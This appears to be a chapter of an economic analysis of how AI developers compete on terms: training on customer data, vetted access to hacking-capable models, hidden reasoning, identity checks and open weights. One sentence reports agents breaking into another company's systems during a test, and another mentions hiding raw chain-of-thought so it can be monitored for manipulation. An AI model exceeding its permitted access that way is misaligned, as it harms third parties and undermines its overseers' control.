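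A large collection of data can also contain the wrong kind of data. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email, on whether Google's huge store of messages was a threat. He thought the messages were useless for automating scheduling because they included no negotiations between a software agent and a person. Similarly, a billion chats about recipes and homework may not help much to train an agent that closes a company's accounts. Records of accountants using such an agent would help more, and those belong mainly to business customers.

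### Consumer defaults converge

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they had turned the setting on, as Wheeler (2025) records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. On August 28, 2025, it announced the change to an opt-out model in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions. Existing users had until October 8 to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. If they allow it, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. It excludes chats they delete from future training.

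Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. The law firm Goldfarb told clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that training was the default and that users had to opt out. Anthropic said the data would improve skills such as coding and reasoning and help its safety systems flag fewer harmless conversations. It didn't mention competitors, but OpenAI was already training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless users opted out, and Google had similar terms for its Gemini app. Anthropic had asked less of consumers than these rivals did, and it moved to match them.

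Google went further in 2026 by tying training to search history. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Adds Opt-Out of AI Training on Future Search Activity* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Google could train on users' activity in services such as Search, Maps and Translate unless they turned off their search history entirely. Jungco (2026), in *Google Will Let You Opt Out of AI Training*, notes that turning it off also stopped new conversations from being saved in AI Mode, Google's search chatbot.

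On November 30, Google announced in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) that it would separate the two settings, letting users keep their history while opting out of training on future activity. The new setting will reach users over the coming months. Google had recently promised a similar one for the Gemini app, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*. OpenAI made a similar change in 2024. From 2023 until then, ChatGPT users who switched off training also lost their saved history. Google gave no reason for its change, so it is unclear whether it was responding to rivals, complaints or regulators.

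The three companies have therefore converged on training on customer data by default, while letting users opt out without losing their saved history, or planning to soon. The opt-out makes this position stable because a consumer who objects to training can change a setting and stay, unlike the sensitive customers in the two-developer game. A rival that trained only with permission would therefore attract few people.

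A developer that asks users before training on their data would also give up a lot of data. Suppose that 80 of 100 users leave training on when it is the default, but only 10 would turn it on themselves. The developer that asks first then gets an eighth as much data. In the logarithmic example, that is three halvings, which lower quality by 15 points if the developer has no other data. Part of the gap between 80 and 10 comes from users who never look at the setting, so developers' convergence on training by default doesn't show that consumers are content with it.

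### Why businesses get a different promise

Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial customers, including those who use the API or buy Claude through Amazon or Google. OpenAI's developer documentation lists no part of its API as using customer data for training, even the parts that store files until the customer deletes them.

Businesses have more to lose than most consumers. A company's prompts may contain source code, plans for a takeover or a client's secrets, and a model trained on them might help its competitors. Many companies also owe their own clients confidentiality. So probably many more customers would refuse to allow training than refuse storage.

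If 80% of business customers would leave over training on their data, a developer with 50 customers would lose 40 of them by being the only one to insist on it. It could then train on only ten customers' data. Offering an opt-out wouldn't add much data, because companies employ people to read contracts, and most of those that objected would opt out. So the developer could lose most of its customers by refusing to promise not to train, and it would give up little data by making that promise.

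The promise is also easy to compare. A buyer can ask every supplier a yes-or-no question about training, whereas retention terms have exceptions that take a lawyer to interpret. After OpenAI made the promise in March 2023, any rival that didn't would have stood out. No developer gains by being the only one to openly drop it, which helps explain why it has lasted without a law or an agreement between developers.

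Whether the business promise applies depends on the type of account, not the content of the conversation. An engineer who works on an employer's code through a personal Claude Pro account falls under the consumer terms, so Anthropic may train on that code unless the engineer has opted out. A company that wants the promise to cover all its work has to keep its staff from using personal accounts for work.

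### How far outsiders can check

Customers can't inspect what went into a model, because developers keep their training data secret. A customer could test whether a developer trained on its prompts by planting invented facts in them, such as the name of a product that doesn't exist, and asking later models about those facts. If a model produced the name, that would be strong evidence of training, but a negative result would prove little, because a model can learn how good analysts structure a deal from thousands of examples without being able to repeat any of them.

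An independent auditor with enough access could trace data from a developer's storage to its training runs. Ordinary security audits mostly examine who can reach the data and how the developer protects it, not how the developer uses it. Without the first kind of audit, customers rely on contracts, the threat of lawsuits and the chance that an employee would report a violation.

Customers can get stronger protection by buying through a cloud company that doesn't share their data with the model's developer, because a developer can't train on data it never receives. AWS says Bedrock works this way. Bedrock customers then have to trust Amazon, which develops its own models.

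Even a developer that keeps its promise can learn something about its customers. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes analytics and usage statistics. A developer could learn from such figures, for example, that insurers' use of its model was growing quickly, and use that to help decide which product to build next. Data security experts told Forlini that AI companies may have such subtle ways to gain insights without training directly on the data, but they didn't identify a case in which this had happened.

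### The complaint that customers pay twice

In July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies that they "pay for intelligence twice", once with money and again with the knowledge they reveal to make the model useful. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Forlini reports that some executives fear their know-how will reach competitors, or that OpenAI and Anthropic will use it to build competing products. Both developers say they don't train on business customers' data.

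Dinneen and Vagle develop the fear into an argument about incentives in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (2026), published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. They expect the temptation to change or evade the no-training promise to grow with the developers' market power. Their argument then runs as a loop:

1. Information from businesses makes the leading models more capable.
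2. The gap between these models and open-weight alternatives widens.
3. Customers become more dependent on the leading developers.
4. The developers gain enough expertise in particular industries to compete with their own customers there.

Prüfer and Schottmüller give the last step some support by showing that a firm can use data from one market to improve its product in a connected one, and so come to dominate both. The objection that a large data set may contain the wrong kind of data is also weaker here, because a law firm's exchanges with a model are close to ideal material for building a legal product.

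It is less certain that a developer tempted to break its promise would do so. Suppose that training secretly on business data would earn a developer an extra 5, and that exposure would cost it 100 in lost customers. Breaking the promise pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. If customers were so dependent that exposure would cost just 20, breaking it would pay if the chance were below 25%. Dinneen and Vagle's argument is therefore strongest when customers can no longer leave. At present, many large companies use several suppliers, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

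A developer can also compete with its customers without misusing their data. Anthropic sells Claude Code while supplying models to companies that make rival programming tools. It could have learned from its own sales that programming was a large market, and it can hire experts or buy data to enter another industry. A new product that competes with a customer's is therefore weak evidence that the developer broke its promise. The customer still has reason to be careful, because the developer now has more to gain from the customer's secrets.

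The critics also have commercial interests. Microsoft resells the leading developers' models, but it also sells its own AI products and the computing companies need to run models themselves. Palantir sells software that sits between a company's data and the models the company uses, so it benefits if customers are wary of dealing with developers directly. Rob Gregory, who told Forlini that any risk of a model training on company data was unacceptable, is the security chief of Optiv, a firm that advises businesses on cybersecurity. The developers are just as self-interested in denying the critics' claims, because their sales to businesses depend on customers believing those denials.

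## Why some restrictions spread from one developer to the next

OpenAI didn't match Anthropic's storage rule, but developers have matched each other on other restrictions. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserved some of their models' hacking abilities for vetted customers. All three also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and both Anthropic and OpenAI ask some customers for a government ID.

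When two developers adopt the same restriction within weeks of each other, the second may have copied the first, but it may also have run into the same problem or wanted the restriction all along. The difference should matter to a developer that hopes to lead by example, since its example achieves little if its rivals would have acted anyway.

### Five routes

A restriction can spread by imitation, when a developer adopts a rule only because a rival has it. Developers can also end up with the same restriction in at least five other ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

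Developers may restrict their models independently because they face the same threat. They build their models in similar ways, so the models tend to become dangerous in similar ways within a few months of each other. A developer acting independently would probably have plans or written thresholds that predate its rival's restriction, and test results showing that its own model crossed those thresholds. A developer imitating its rival would act soon after the rival did, whatever its own tests showed.

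A developer may also want a restriction but be afraid to annoy customers alone, so it waits until a rival has acted first and taken the blame. This is the coordination game again, in which strict terms benefit a developer only if its rival has them too. Internal drafts would show whether the developer had been waiting, but outsiders seldom see those. They can look for a follower that, within days of its rival's launch, launches something that must have taken months to build.

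Sometimes the pressure comes from buyers, insurers or officials, who see one developer's rule and begin to expect it from everyone. A follower will then probably change its terms when the requirement takes effect, and its rule will probably be closer to the requirement than to the rival's version. Developers that don't sell to those buyers would have no reason to change.

A developer has a reason to restrict access even if no one else does, because rivals can otherwise improve their own models by training them on its outputs, a practice called distillation. A restriction meant to prevent this should be tightest on the outputs most useful for training, and it should loosen when equally good material becomes free elsewhere. A developer that adopted the restriction only to imitate a rival would have no particular reason to loosen it then.

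Finally, limited release brings publicity. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, and a rival may want the same attention. This is similar to imitation, but the rival is copying the marketing and may not care about the rule. Publicity becomes the more likely explanation if outsiders find the restricted model no better than those already on sale, or if its developer soon releases it to everyone without new safeguards.

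### Vetted access to hacking abilities

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Developers have responded with trusted access, and the table lists the main steps.

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | OpenAI | Announces a coming trusted access programme |
| December 18, 2025 | OpenAI | Describes an invite-only pilot |
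| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Launches Trusted Access for Cyber |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Limits Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing |
| April 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to its highest access tiers |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5 to the public, keeps Mythos 5 restricted |
| July 21, 2026 | Google | Announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners |
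| September 2, 2026 | Google | Launches the Fairwind Program |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first |
| October 6, 2026 | Anthropic | Opens three tiers of vetted access |

OpenAI's programme came before Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI announced it in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), almost four months before Glasswing, and described the pilot in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). The full launch, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), came two months before Glasswing. Google introduced an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, even earlier, in April 2025, according to BetaNews' *Google launches Sec-Gemini v1 AI model to improve cybersecurity defense* (2025). But Google invited people to request early access through a form, which looks more like an ordinary product trial than a restriction on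 a dangerous model.

OpenAI sold its general model widely, with safeguards that blocked risky requests, and relaxed them for people who verified their identity. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld an entire general-purpose model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI therefore can't have copied the idea of vetting from Anthropic, but it may have copied the limited release of a leading model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the Astra launch as an echo of Mythos.

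The early dates support the explanation that developers were responding to a shared threat. In a December post, OpenAI reported that its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It was already planning as though each new model might reach "High", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework, and it expected that people might be able to misuse any leading developer's model for hacking. In February, it launched the programme and deployed the first model it treated as High.

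The two companies' models also became dangerous at about the same time. GPT-5.5 was released about two weeks after Project Glasswing began. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported tests suggesting that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* also describes the restricted version as roughly equal to Mythos.

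It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic when it published *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) on April 14, a week after Project Glasswing. A week is very little time to train and test a special version of a model, so the work had probably begun earlier. But the post also reads as an answer to Anthropic. OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". TechInformed notes that OpenAI's wider plan rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few chosen organisations. OpenAI was restricting its most permissive model while competing with Anthropic on who could use it.

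OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what each tier allows. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw. Vetted users can get the demonstration, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live server. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one, so most customers gave up little when OpenAI limited access to it.

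The case that Google decided independently is weaker. Google had been a Glasswing partner for more than three months when Popa and Flynn (2026) announced its restricted model in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*. They cite the danger of misuse and report that the model found serious flaws in Google's own systems within two hours and wrote a reliable exploit. But they name no threshold that the model had crossed, and two rivals had already gotten customers used to vetting. The cover provided by those rivals, or a new industry standard, could explain the timing as well as a shared threat could.

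Google was also selling its model, which Popa and Flynn present as a cheaper alternative to large security models. They left recent rival models out of one test because safeguards made those models refuse the task. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the Fairwind Program had more than 650 partners. So Google matched its rivals in vetting customers but competed on price and on how much work its model would do for approved customers.

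Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. It put Fable 5 on general sale and kept only Mythos 5 for approved partners. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that OpenAI was already using a similar two-tier system. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. This process is closer to OpenAI's February design than to the closed list of partners in April.

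OpenAI and Anthropic even share some detailed conditions. OpenAI required users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing from June 1. Anthropic already requires this for its higher tiers and will require it for its lowest from December 15. A shared threat explains why both companies vet their customers, but not why their conditions are so similar. One may have copied the other, or both may have followed the security industry, which commonly recommends this protection.

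Officials became more involved as the programmes grew. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. The Decoder reported in May that the White House was considering rules for such releases, and CyberScoop reported that the administration signed an order on AI security hours after Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing in June. Anthropic now reviews applications for its top tier with the US government. Government involvement may help keep the restrictions in place, but it can't explain why OpenAI began planning them the previous December. Buyers mostly pushed for wider access. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview.

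That demand makes vetting profitable, because a developer that vets its customers can still sell them the restricted ability. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Those prices were two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

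### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos fear-based marketing, according to a TechCrunch story reprinted by AIChief. Other critics also thought Anthropic was exaggerating. On April 30, Altman announced in a post quoted by Neowin that OpenAI would give GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" first. The two decisions differed, since OpenAI was still selling ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public. But OpenAI had accepted that some hacking tools should go only to vetted users, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of Anthropic's restriction as marketing.

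The sceptics have a good argument about incentives. A developer loses fewer sales by withholding a weak model than a strong one, so the decision to withhold is not, on its own, evidence of how capable the model is. Both companies were also considering selling shares to the public, which made a reputation for having the most powerful model very valuable to them.

Anthropic's reply cites the thousands of serious flaws that it said Mythos Preview had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had survived for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers had repaired both. For many flaws that weren't yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that anyone could later check that it had known about them in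 April. Anthropic's partners included competitors, who could compare the model with their own.

This is better evidence than a warning, and it persuaded Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The similar test results for GPT-5.5 also count against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, although they suggest that Mythos was less exceptional than the publicity implied.

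The wider release came nine weeks after the restriction began. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell such models widely once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent many security requests to an older model. A sceptic might still see the restriction as a short publicity campaign that ended once it had succeeded. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, acknowledges that some observers saw an effort to impress the market, but considers it reasonable to have a restricted model and a public one while security teams prepare.

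Astra's restricted launch was much shorter. OpenAI said ordinary customers would get the model "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such a short delay does a developer almost no harm and attracts attention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a real concern. It describes several weeks of delays to parts of the model's development and release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Some of the delay followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so a rival's example wasn't the main cause.

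A company can believe that its model is dangerous and also enjoy the publicity. But publicity doesn't make a restriction work, and an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos Preview despite the restrictions on access.

### Reasoning that customers can't read

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview on September 12, 2024, it announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that customers would see a summary of these steps but not the original. One reason was that OpenAI wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which meant letting the model write freely, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other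 developers to train their models on the reasoning.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed users all of its reasoning. On February 6, OpenAI began to show a more detailed version of the reasoning of its o3-mini model. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the change to competition from R1, and the timing makes that plausible. But OpenAI did not fully match DeepSeek. Its researcher Noam Brown said in a post carried by Mezha (2025) that users still weren't seeing the raw chain of thought.

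Protection against copying can explain both why a developer hides its model's reasoning and why it later shows more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hiding the reasoning saves the developer 5, because rivals can't train on it, and costs it 2 in lost customers. The developer hides it. A rival then publishes reasoning of similar quality. Copiers can use that instead, so hiding now saves only 1. Customers who want to see how a model works can switch to the rival, so hiding costs 4, and the developer does better to show more. If it later builds a much better model, the rival's published reasoning becomes a poor substitute, and hiding may be worthwhile again.

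OpenAI's safety reason explains why it kept the raw chain of thought hidden after DeepSeek's release. The release didn't reduce the value of monitoring a chain of thought that the model writes freely, so OpenAI could offer customers a fuller summary without showing them the original. Commercial pressure seems to have affected how much detail customers saw.

In May 2025, Google replaced the visible reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries. VentureBeat described the visible reasoning as one of the model's key advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3, because developers used it to find where an answer had gone wrong. Publicity can't explain the change, since Google gave up a feature that customers liked and gained nothing it could advertise. In the same month, Anthropic offered summaries for its Claude 4 models, after showing the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

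Google may have expected less criticism for hiding Gemini's raw reasoning because OpenAI had already been hiding o1's for eight months. Customers complained anyway in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and one wrote that DeepSeek R1 was now more valuable to them than Gemini. Google's users had built their work around the raw reasoning before Google removed it, whereas OpenAI's users had never had access to o1's. The thread doesn't show how many customers left.

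Replying in the same thread, Google promised to improve the summaries and predicted that raw reasoning could become a "critical requirement" for AI systems as they took on more steps. It had also just added encrypted "thought signatures", which let a customer's program pass the model's reasoning back to it in the next step without being able to read it. Anthropic's encrypted reasoning blocks do much the same. This design lets customers build agents while withholding the text that a copier would want, as one would expect if copying were a main concern.

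Leading closed models have since come to show summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro Preview complains that the summaries stopped arriving. The service this developer expected already left out the original reasoning. Once all the main closed developers hide their reasoning, a customer who objects can switch only to an open model, so each developer loses fewer customers by keeping the restriction. The three developers could have decided separately, but each one's decision made it easier for the others to keep theirs.

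### Identity checks and regional bans

Developers also restrict access based on customers' identity and location. OpenAI began blocking use of its API from China in July 2024. In April 2025, it introduced organisation verification for some of its advanced models, which requires someone at the customer to show a government ID. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

On September 5, 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions from location to ownership, barring companies more than 50% owned by firms based in regions it doesn't serve, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. It argued that such owners could be forced to share data with their governments and could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

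Developers hoped to stop the kind of copying that OpenAI and Anthropic alleged in 2026. In February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, but by its figures the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer. If each account had needed its own ID, the copiers would have had to borrow or forge about 24,000 of them.

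Around April 2026, Anthropic began to require an ID and a live selfie for certain features. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that fail the check or connect from unsupported places. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal duties, so copying a rival was at most one motive among several. OpenAI had introduced its own check a year earlier, which is a long gap for simple imitation. The growth of fraudulent accounts and the release of more dangerous models during that year are better explanations.

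The risk of being copied also gives a follower a reason to restrict access once the leader has. A company that can't get enough answers from the best model to copy it will turn to the next best. If the developer of that model doesn't check identities, it becomes the easiest target, just as a loose developer attracts displaced misuse. The follower has less to protect than the leader, but the leader's restriction has made attempts to copy the follower's model more likely.

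The ownership rule will probably spread less easily than identity checks. A check takes most honest customers a few minutes, although some will refuse to hand over a passport. The ownership rule turns away paying companies, including subsidiaries with no interest in building a model, and a developer that didn't adopt it could sell to them. Government pressure could still lead developers to adopt the rule, because a company that relies on government contracts may not want to be the last to serve Chinese-owned firms.

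Restrictions against copying can also go further than customers will accept. Fable 5 blocked requests related to distillation, and it also had the hidden limits on frontier AI development that Anthropic soon made visible. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!* objects to the limits even when users know about them, comparing them to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. Unlike blocks on distillation, which mainly hurt copiers, limits on AI research affect legitimate customers who build their own models, and a rival can win their business by not imposing such limits.

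### Conditions for spreading

The two-developer game can represent these cases with one addition. Let σ be the share of customers who would leave over a restriction, and let b be what a developer gains from restricting whatever its rival does, for example from selling vetted access or from slowing down copiers. Undercutting a strict rival then pays only if

50σm > Δ + d + b.

With the earlier costs, a margin of 1 and a σ of 0.3, the left side is 15 and Δ + d is 12, so undercutting is no longer worthwhile once b exceeds 3. If b is between 3 and 7, the first developer to restrict loses money until its rival follows, but the rival is better off following. If b is above 7, each developer restricts without waiting for the other.

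Vetted cyber access fits these conditions best. Few ordinary customers need a model that attacks live servers, so σ is small. Developers can charge security teams for the restricted version, which adds to b, and their models had all become capable enough for the misuse costs to be serious. Identity checks fit nearly as well. The conditions for hiding a model's reasoning changed when R1 lowered b and raised σ in the same month, and OpenAI loosened that restriction within weeks. The storage rule of June 2026 also addressed a common threat, but it drove away banks and law firms and brought Anthropic little benefit besides better detection.

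The three cases were chosen because the restrictions spread, so they can't prove that these conditions are necessary. Data retention offers a closer comparison, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to ask vetted security users for it. OpenAI warned in April that access to its most permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic requires retention from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, unless they already have an exemption for its newest models. But OpenAI advertised its refusal to require retention from business customers in general. The security users get abilities that the public can't have, and they use them for work that, from outside, looks very much like an attack.

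## Competing through looser terms and open release

A developer that decides not to match a rival's restriction can offer terms that are slightly or much looser. The smallest step is to ask customers for less in return for the same kind of service, as OpenAI did when it continued to offer zero data retention (ZDR). A larger step is to let customers reach the developer's model through other companies' software, or to permit uses that the rival forbids. The largest is to publish the model's weights, which means giving up the technical means to enforce any terms.

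Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse than loosening a contract term, so rivals respond to the two differently. A developer can rewrite a contract term within weeks, so a rival may wait to see whether a looser one lasts. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so rivals have to plan for the free model to still be available next year.

### Letting customers bring their own tools

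Programmers often use an AI model through a separate program that reads their files, runs commands and sends requests to the model. Anthropic makes one, Claude Code. Others, such as the open-source OpenCode, work with models from many developers. In 2025 Anthropic sold Claude to programmers either by the token, through its API, or for a flat fee of up to $200 a month. Some people used a flat-fee account to sign in to OpenCode, which identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

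On January 9, 2026, Anthropic began to block customers from using flat-fee Claude subscriptions in outside tools such as OpenCode. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said such tools broke the company's terms and produced unusual traffic that made faults hard to diagnose. Customers could still use Claude in OpenCode if they paid by the token. Within days, OpenAI was working with OpenCode's makers to let ChatGPT subscribers use their flat-fee accounts there. In April, Anthropic's subscriptions also stopped covering OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent whose creator had joined OpenAI in February.

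Flat fees explain part of Anthropic's decision. Suppose a typical subscriber pays $200 a month and uses $100 worth of computing, while one who leaves an agent running all night pays the same and uses $600 worth. Anthropic then needs four typical subscribers to cover the loss on each heavy user. Outside tools may attract the heavy users.

Outside tools also lower the switching cost, s, because a user can pick another model from a menu and keep everything else. Katz and Shapiro's 1985 paper *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* showed that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Many programmers regarded Claude Code as the leading coding agent in January 2026, so OpenAI had more to gain than Anthropic from tools that made it easy to change models.

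The restriction doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that business customers were still paying its premium prices, despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. This is only indirect evidence, because the limits on outside tools mainly affected individual subscribers.

### Permitting what a rival forbids

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give way by a deadline of February 27, 2026. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military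 contractors. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks.

It is debatable how much looser OpenAI's terms were. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected, so the agreement's limits depended more on existing law and on OpenAI's own technical safeguards. A few days later, after heavy criticism, Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

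Many consumers took Anthropic's side. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a single day on February 28. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store that weekend.

In the two-developer game, every customer who cares about the terms wants them looser. Here the government wanted looser terms but many consumers wanted stricter ones, so offering looser terms won OpenAI one large customer and drove away some small ones. If OpenAI's agreement was worth $100 million a year, losing about 420,000 subscribers at $20 a month would cancel out that revenue. OpenAI may not have lost that many, because few people uninstall an app on a normal day and a 295% jump in uninstalls can come from a small share of users. Some of those users probably paid nothing or came back later.

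The government could also punish Anthropic in ways that ordinary customers can't. A bank that dislikes a supplier's terms can only switch suppliers, but the supply-chain label also put Anthropic's business with other customers at risk. Refusing the department's terms could therefore cost Anthropic far more than one contract.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still attach a licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes terms that let many developers use the model for free but limit commercial use. A large company will probably obey such a licence because Meta could sue it, but someone who plans to commit a crime with the model has little reason to obey it.

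Customers can run an open-weight model on machines they control or rent access to it from a hosting company. Meta listed seven API platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release.

A customer that rents an open-weight model still has to trust the host with its data, but it can choose a host for its data terms and later move to another host while keeping the same model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of hosts on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, grew from 78 to 131 in a year. With so many hosts, a developer that publishes its weights can't impose a data-storage rule even on customers who never download them.

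### Why give a model away?

Training a leading model is very expensive, so a company that gives one away needs another way to profit from it. Lerner and Tirole set out the basic answer in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), which is about ordinary software. They compared releasing a program to giving away razors in order to sell blades. The blades are a complement, meaning a product that people buy more of when the other gets cheaper. A release pays if the extra profit on complements is larger than the profit the firm would have made by selling the program. With one more cost added for AI, the condition is

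C > R + L,

where C is the extra profit on complements, R is the profit the developer gives up by not selling exclusive access, and L is what it loses because rivals can learn from the weights.

Suppose C is 5 and L is 1 for each of two developers. One is behind its rivals and would earn only 2 by selling access, so it publishes its weights and is better off by 2. The other leads the market and would earn 20 from access, so it stays closed. Lerner and Tirole likewise expected firms to be most tempted to release a program when they were too small to compete in the main market or were falling behind the leader. Habibi similarly finds that a large quality lead makes open release less likely.

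Several of the companies behind open models also sell chips or cloud services that can run them. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that open-weight models could spread the use of AI and so increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Amazon lets anyone download its open-weight model Ergo and run it on their own hardware. But *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo's fastest mode uses Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service on Amazon's cloud.

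A developer may also hope that its model will become a standard. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares the Chinese open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He argues that if a generation of programmers builds on Kimi or Qwen, those models will become the base for the next generation of software. The comparison may overstate how hard it is to switch models. Moving a program from Linux to another system may take a lot of work, but many programs only exchange text with a model and can use a different one after some testing.

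The prospect of free help from outsiders is a weaker reason to release an AI model openly than to release ordinary software openly. Lerner and Tirole explained that skilled programmers contribute to open projects without pay partly because good work gets them noticed by employers. Outsiders can adapt their own copies of an AI model, but they can't easily rebuild or correct the original, because developers keep the training data to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

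A paid product can keep its lead over a free rival. In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (2006), Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat modelled competition between Windows, priced to maximise long-run profit, and Linux, which is free. Both become more valuable as more people use them. If the two have equal costs and the paid product starts with more users, it stays ahead, however strongly use improves the free one, because its owner looks ahead and lowers the price enough to keep users from leaving. The result can change if large buyers such as governments choose the free product for its potential.

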